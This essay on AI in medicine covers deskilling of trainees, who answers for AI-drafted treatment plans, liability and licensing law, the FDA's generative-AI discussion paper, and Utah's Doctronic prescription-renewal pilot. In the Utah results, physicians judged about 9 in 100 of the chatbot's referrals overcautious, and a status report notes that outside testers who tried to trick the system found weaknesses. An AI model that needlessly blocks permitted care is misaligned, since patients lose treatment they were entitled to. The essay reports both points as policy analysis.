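Today's supervisors learned by seeing thousands of patients. The physician in the example who covers 80 patients a day sees only eight of them herself, compared with 24 in an ordinary clinic. A trainee in her place would see a third as many patients, mostly those whom an assistant and a model could not manage. These cases would be instructive, but a trainee who has not felt many ordinary abdomens would find it hard to recognize an unusual one.

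Doctors who do better with a tool may not keep that improvement without it. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had the software, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after it was removed. Almost all of the remaining gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors. Some of these doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so a small lasting benefit is possible. The students in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* did far better with a model, but that result does not show how they would do later without one.

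Senior doctors disagree about how much this matters. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports on a conference where Eric Poon of Duke Health asked which skills physicians need to retain for when AI is unavailable. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, recalled similar fears about keyhole surgery. He had worried that younger surgeons would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they could deal with many complications without opening it.

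Chehade's comparison is reassuring only if models become able to deal with their own mistakes, as keyhole surgery largely did. Hospitals would then need fewer supervisors anyway. Until then, somebody has to be able to work without the model. epocrates notes that medical schools still train students for tasks that the *JAMA* paper predicts AI will take over, but a supervisor needs many of the same skills to judge whether a model has done those tasks well.

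One compromise is to have trainees commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first did about as well overall as those who saw the model's analysis first, but they scored about 9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. A teaching hospital might accept the lower scores if trainees learned more this way, but the trial did not test whether they do.

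## Who answers for the decision, and what the law requires

A clinic might still want a physician to review a decision even if her review did not improve accuracy, because somebody has to answer for it. "Responsibility" in medicine covers three duties that usually fall to one person, and pairing less-trained staff with models could separate them.

### Three duties after one mistake

Suppose the man with chest pain sees a medical assistant who uses a model. The model suggests acid reflux, and a physician in another building approves the plan. The man goes home with tablets and has a heart attack on Saturday.

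The model proposed a plan without an electrocardiogram and the physician agreed to it after a few minutes with the notes, so it is hard to say which of them decided that the patient didn't need one. Someone may also be liable, which means having to pay compensation or face a licensing board. A program can do neither, so the patient's lawyers would look to the physician, the clinic or the software company. Someone also owes him further care and an explanation of why nobody tested his heart. He needs a doctor to take charge of his treatment now.

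In an ordinary visit, the same physician makes the decision, is liable for it, and explains it to the patient afterwards. Here, the explanation might come from an assistant who never understood the plan, or from a physician the patient has never met.

### Parsons and Rodman on accountability

In an October 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue that accountability is the clinician's lasting role. Rodman was a senior author of the Boston emergency study, so he is unlikely to underrate models.

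According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the two accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records. They think deciding what to do next is different, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Guidelines are based on the people researchers happened to study, but many patients have several diseases at once, difficult living conditions, or goals that no trial measured. Good clinicians therefore often depart from the technically correct answer, as Brett Feldman did for his scabies patient who had no shower, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

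Parsons and Rodman write that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". If she expects to see the patient again, she also considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things go badly. They add that she truly owns the decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in how it turns out.

A model could recommend the same departure from the guideline if somebody told it about the shower, so the argument has to rest on who answers for the choice. That argument is weakest where it relies on the doctor having something to lose. Fear of blame can make a doctor careful, but it can also lead her to order a scan that protects her more than it helps the patient.

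### A hundred plans a day

The condition is hard for a supervisor to meet. Suppose a physician approves 100 drafted plans in an eight-hour day and sees ten of those patients herself for 20 minutes each. That leaves 280 minutes for reviewing, or 2.8 minutes per plan, which is enough time to check a dose or notice an allergy but not to think through what each patient should do.

The supervising physician's risk of being sued also grows. Suppose one plan in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit. Over 220 working days she approves 22,000 plans, so she can expect about two lawsuits a year. A physician who sees 24 patients a day makes 5,280 such decisions over the same period and can expect one lawsuit every two years or so. The supervisor can therefore expect about four times as many lawsuits, with about a seventh of the time for each decision. By Parsons and Rodman's own test, her accountability for most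 of those plans is nominal, so the argument counts against using her this way, even though it sounds like a defence of the supervising physician.

She might do better to write rules for which patients the staff and the model may treat without her, such as adults with stable blood pressure, and spend her time on the 10 or 15 plans a day that involve a real choice. She could fairly answer for a rule she had written, provided she also learned what happened to the patients treated under it.

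Either version requires a physician who can work through a case unaided. Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Tool or Teammate?*, apply the same principle to medical schools. They argue that accountability, not AI's capabilities, should govern how AI enters training, and they discuss protecting some practice without AI.

### The American Medical Association's version

The AMA's framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), lists five enduring responsibilities for physicians: human connection, clinical judgment, stewardship of technology, leading changes in medical practice and advancing the profession. It includes accountability under clinical judgment, as something patients will still need from physicians because technology alone cannot provide it.

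The framework would give physicians a larger role than Parsons and Rodman would. Physicians would help define which work they should keep and which they can safely leave to other staff, technology, or patients. Less-trained staff could work with models, as long as physicians lead. But the framework sets no condition like Parsons and Rodman's, so a physician who approved 100 or even 500 plans a day might satisfy it. The association represents physicians, so its conclusion that they should be in charge is unsurprising.

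Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked Owens whether anyone would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room for chest pain. Most people with a hospital nearby would say no, but the question is harder for someone who would otherwise see nobody.

### Holding companies and clinics to account

Parsons and Rodman's argument rules out the model as the accountable party, because a model has nothing to lose, but it does not rule out the company that sells the model or the clinic that chose to use it. The company has something to lose and can pay compensation. It can also correct a fault for every patient at once, whereas a physician corrects one plan at a time.

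In *Clinician in the loop*, an article in *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon (2026) goes further and argues that putting a clinician in charge of checking AI shifts responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors. In the article's example, a specialist examines a thyroid gland by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have needless and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to reassure the patient and document her reasons for not taking a biopsy, and the patient may suffer if the tool was right. The tool's maker faces no such choice. The objection is even stronger if Emanuel and Khosla are right that a physician's review tends to make a model's results worse, because the physician would then be there mainly to take the blame.

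But companies don't always act as this argument assumes. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that vendors should be responsible for keeping their products working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

Compensation is also the easiest of the three duties to move to a company. The company could pay the man with chest pain and perhaps explain what its software had done, but it could not discuss with him whether to have heart surgery. A clinic could give that job to a nurse or physician who had no part in the original decision, as hospitals often do when a patient changes doctors. Someone has to know the patient, but that person doesn't have to be the one who pays for the mistake.

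### What American law assumes

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe medication, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. States license and discipline those professionals, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A program that makes clinical decisions resembles both a professional and a device.

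State law also determines how much supervision other staff need. Some states cap how many physician assistants one physician can supervise. A model does not change the limits on medical assistants. Even if it gives the right diagnosis, they may not act on it until a licensed clinician adopts it. California requires a medical assistant's supervisor to be in the building, so a clinic there could not ordinarily rely only on a physician in another city. It would need at least a nurse practitioner or physician assistant on site, which reduces the saving.

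A malpractice claim requires a clinician, because the court judges whether a professional was as careful as a competent colleague would have been. An employer is usually liable for its staff's negligence as well. In a claim against a software maker, the patient typically has to show instead that a product was defective, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. If a physician approved the plan, suing her is the more familiar route.

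Payment works in much the same way, since insurers pay for services that a recognized provider performed or supervised. Two model bills for state legislatures would change this. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group of legislators and businesses, would make clinical AI a new type of healthcare provider with its own identification and state-funded payment. *Unleashing Clinical AI*, from the Cicero Institute, an advocacy group, is meant to turn clinical AI from a "cost center" into a billable service. Until such a bill passes, a clinic may need a physician's signature to be paid, whether or not her review helps anyone.

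The Cicero bill would also limit what companies in a state test programme pay for harms such as pain and suffering, if they follow the programme's rules. The limit would encourage companies to take part, but a retired patient, who has no lost wages to claim, could lose most of their compensation.

### Kenya puts responsibility in the room

Kenyan law differs in letting licensed clinical officers treat patients without a physician approving each case. When Vyonne Njeri got the yellow alert to check the infant's heart, she decided what to do and referred him herself.

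Adding a model in Kenya did not change who was responsible, because a qualified clinical officer was already making the decisions and the model only advised her. In the American version, the person in the room is not allowed to decide anything, so the law requires a remote physician to take part in every case. Kenya's arrangement depends on three years of training for each officer, so a country that wanted to copy it with medical assistants would have to train them for a different job.

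### Licensing a model like a doctor

Some American proposals would give the model itself a legal status. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) asked whether it was time to license AI. They noted that the FDA's software rules mostly covered tools for narrow, well-defined tasks, while language models were already supporting diagnosis and treatment. A bill then before Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would have let AI prescribe without human approval.

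Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel set out a fuller scheme in *JAMA* in spring 2026. Wachter and Emanuel agree on licensing, though they disagree about whether physicians aided by AI will outperform AI alone. Bergman explained the scheme to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians.

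The model would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on the three parts of the US medical licensing examination and any relevant specialty examinations. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, as a resident does, while clinicians reviewed a set number of its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence, lasting a year or two, for particular tasks in that setting. For instance, it might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certificates would bind the states. The clinic's duties would include testing the model on its own patients and reporting harm.

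Most current models would pass the examination, but passing would be little evidence of safety, since people using the models in the Oxford trial did not match the models' own high exam scores. The supervised period would be far more informative than the examination, provided the reviewers examined some of the patients as well as reading the notes.

Bergman thinks that only unsupervised AI can make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of existing physicians limits how much can be gained by having each cover more patients. This seems too pessimistic, since 100,000 physicians each covering 50% more patients, roughly the gain implied by the review times in Google's study, would add the equivalent of 50,000 physicians. His other worry, that heavier patient loads would burn physicians out, is harder to dismiss when a physician has to approve 100 plans a day.

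A licence also works partly as a threat, because a doctor who loses it can no longer earn a living from medicine. The threat would not affect a model, but its developer would lose income if the licence were withdrawn, so licensing a model in effect gives a company the stake in the outcome.

### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. By September, the agency had authorized more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive.

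*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) rates the risk of software on two scales. The first is how much the software does, from informing someone, to directing their action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm a wrong answer could cause. A program that reminds a physician about a vaccine would be near the bottom of both scales, while one that sends people with chest pain home without consulting anyone would be near the top.

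The agency would then assess competence in two stages, loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. The first would use benchmarks to test the software's knowledge and safety on standard sets of cases. The second, "clinical confirmation", would test it in conditions closer to practice, for example with actors as patients, or alongside real care without anyone acting on its answers. Most of the evidence on language models so far would belong to the first stage.

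The paper suggests comparing the software with either a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. A panel is normally the harder standard, since colleagues can correct one another. Software that failed both comparisons might still do good in a district where patients would otherwise see no clinician. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could catch frequent errors, but rare ones might take years to appear.

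The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices is not binding. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington says that formal policy could take months or years, and notes that the discussion paper doesn't say which programs count as medical devices. The discussion paper is clearer that a company that builds a product on another firm's model would have to evaluate the finished product itself.

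### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a programme that lets an AI system take part legally in decisions about prescription renewals. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme of its kind. State officials waived the rules that would have blocked it, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

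A patient logs on to a website run by the company Doctronic and proves her identity. A chatbot asks about her medicines and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes her to one of the company's doctors. It may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose. The list of drugs it can renew began with 191 common medicines and has no controlled drugs or injections. Utah later removed two, including flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

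The programme has three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the chatbot sends renewals directly and physicians check 10% of them afterwards. In the third, physicians check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the programme as still in the first phase about seven months after its launch.

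The state published results for the first five months in May. They work out roughly as follows for every 100 requests.

| What the chatbot did | Requests | What the company's physicians thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 72 | Agreed with about 66, wanted more information on about 6 |
| Passed the patient to a physician | 28 | Agreed with about 19, found about 9 overcautious |

A second physician looked at the six or so disputed renewals and in most cases saw no need for more information. That left about two in 100 requests that neither physician would have approved as they stood. These are good results for a cautious first phase, but the method makes them look better than they are. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the approval rate. Doctronic employed the reviewers, and the sample was small. The reviewers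 also judged each renewal on the information that the chatbot had collected, so they could not have known about a symptom, such as a dizzy spell, that it never asked about. The state has since begun an independent review.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months in, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

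To reach the second phase, Doctronic must complete 250 renewals in a group of medicines, meet its targets and get the office's approval. Even if none of the 250 caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. That result is reassuring enough for a skin cream, but less so for a blood thinner. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it now passes on, but the state has said it is in no hurry for that.

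### The dispute over Utah's programme

The head of Utah's medical licensing board told the Associated Press that the board learned of the programme from the news. In spring 2026, 11 board members asked the state to stop the programme. In their letter, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, they wrote that renewals require "reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses and watch for side effects. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state's AI office has since set up a working group with the board.

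The board's description fits a careful renewal better than a typical one, since busy practices often renew prescriptions without seeing the patient. Doctronic argues that people who cannot get a renewal may stop taking their tablets. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, points out that patients who skip the visit also lose a chance of preventive care. Nobody has yet measured whether that loss outweighs the benefit of keeping people on their tablets. The state limits how many times a patient can renew a medicine before seeing a clinician in person or remotely.

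Mello's main concern is who pays for mistakes. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports her finding that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. The state's contract with the company, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), leaves injured patients free to sue, makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for running the service, and protects the AI office and the state's licensing division from the cost of any claims. The AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

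Every renewal also carries the name and licence of a physician, who approves it "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the system. In the second phase, a physician could therefore be the official prescriber for a patient whose request she never saw. Her accountability in Parsons and Rodman's sense depends on whether she wrote the protocol herself, follows what happens to the patients, and can stop the system. If she only supplies her name, the state has preserved formal medical responsibility without the reasoning behind it.

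Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and it is unclear whether Utah has extended it. The state has also approved AI services that do more than renew prescriptions. Nolla Health, for example, is allowed to use AI to diagnose mild acne and treat it with creams. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

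### The jobs that would remain for physicians

Each of these positions implies a different job for physicians.

| Role | What the physician does | Who would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Sets rules for staff and models, reviews plans, follows results | The American Medical Association |
| Examiner and proceduralist | Examines patients, operates, does other work with the hands | Emanuel and Khosla, by implication |
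| Adviser on hard choices | Helps patients decide which risks to accept | Parsons and Rodman |
| Bearer of liability | Lends a name and a licence to decisions a program makes | Nobody openly, though Utah's later phases come close |

The supervisor formally keeps all three duties, but at 100 plans a day she mostly keeps the liability. If models take over the cognitive tasks on Emanuel and Khosla's list, physicians are left with examining and operating. That work is secure for surgeons but less so for physicians who mainly listen to chests, because nurses with guided ultrasound can already do part of it.

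A physician acting as an adviser would see fewer patients and spend longer with each, such as an 80-year-old deciding whether to have a risky heart operation. The physician would reason about the case and meet the patient again, and so would easily pass Parsons and Rodman's test. But most people come to a clinic for something routine, such as a cough or a repeat prescription, and the adviser role doesn't settle who answers for decisions about their care.

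The physician who bears liability is the cheapest of the four to employ, because one physician can sign for any number of patients. Oskowitz told the Associated Press that he expects doctors who hand routine tasks to Doctronic to manage thousands more patients than they do today. A clinic that needed a physician only to bear liability could buy insurance instead.
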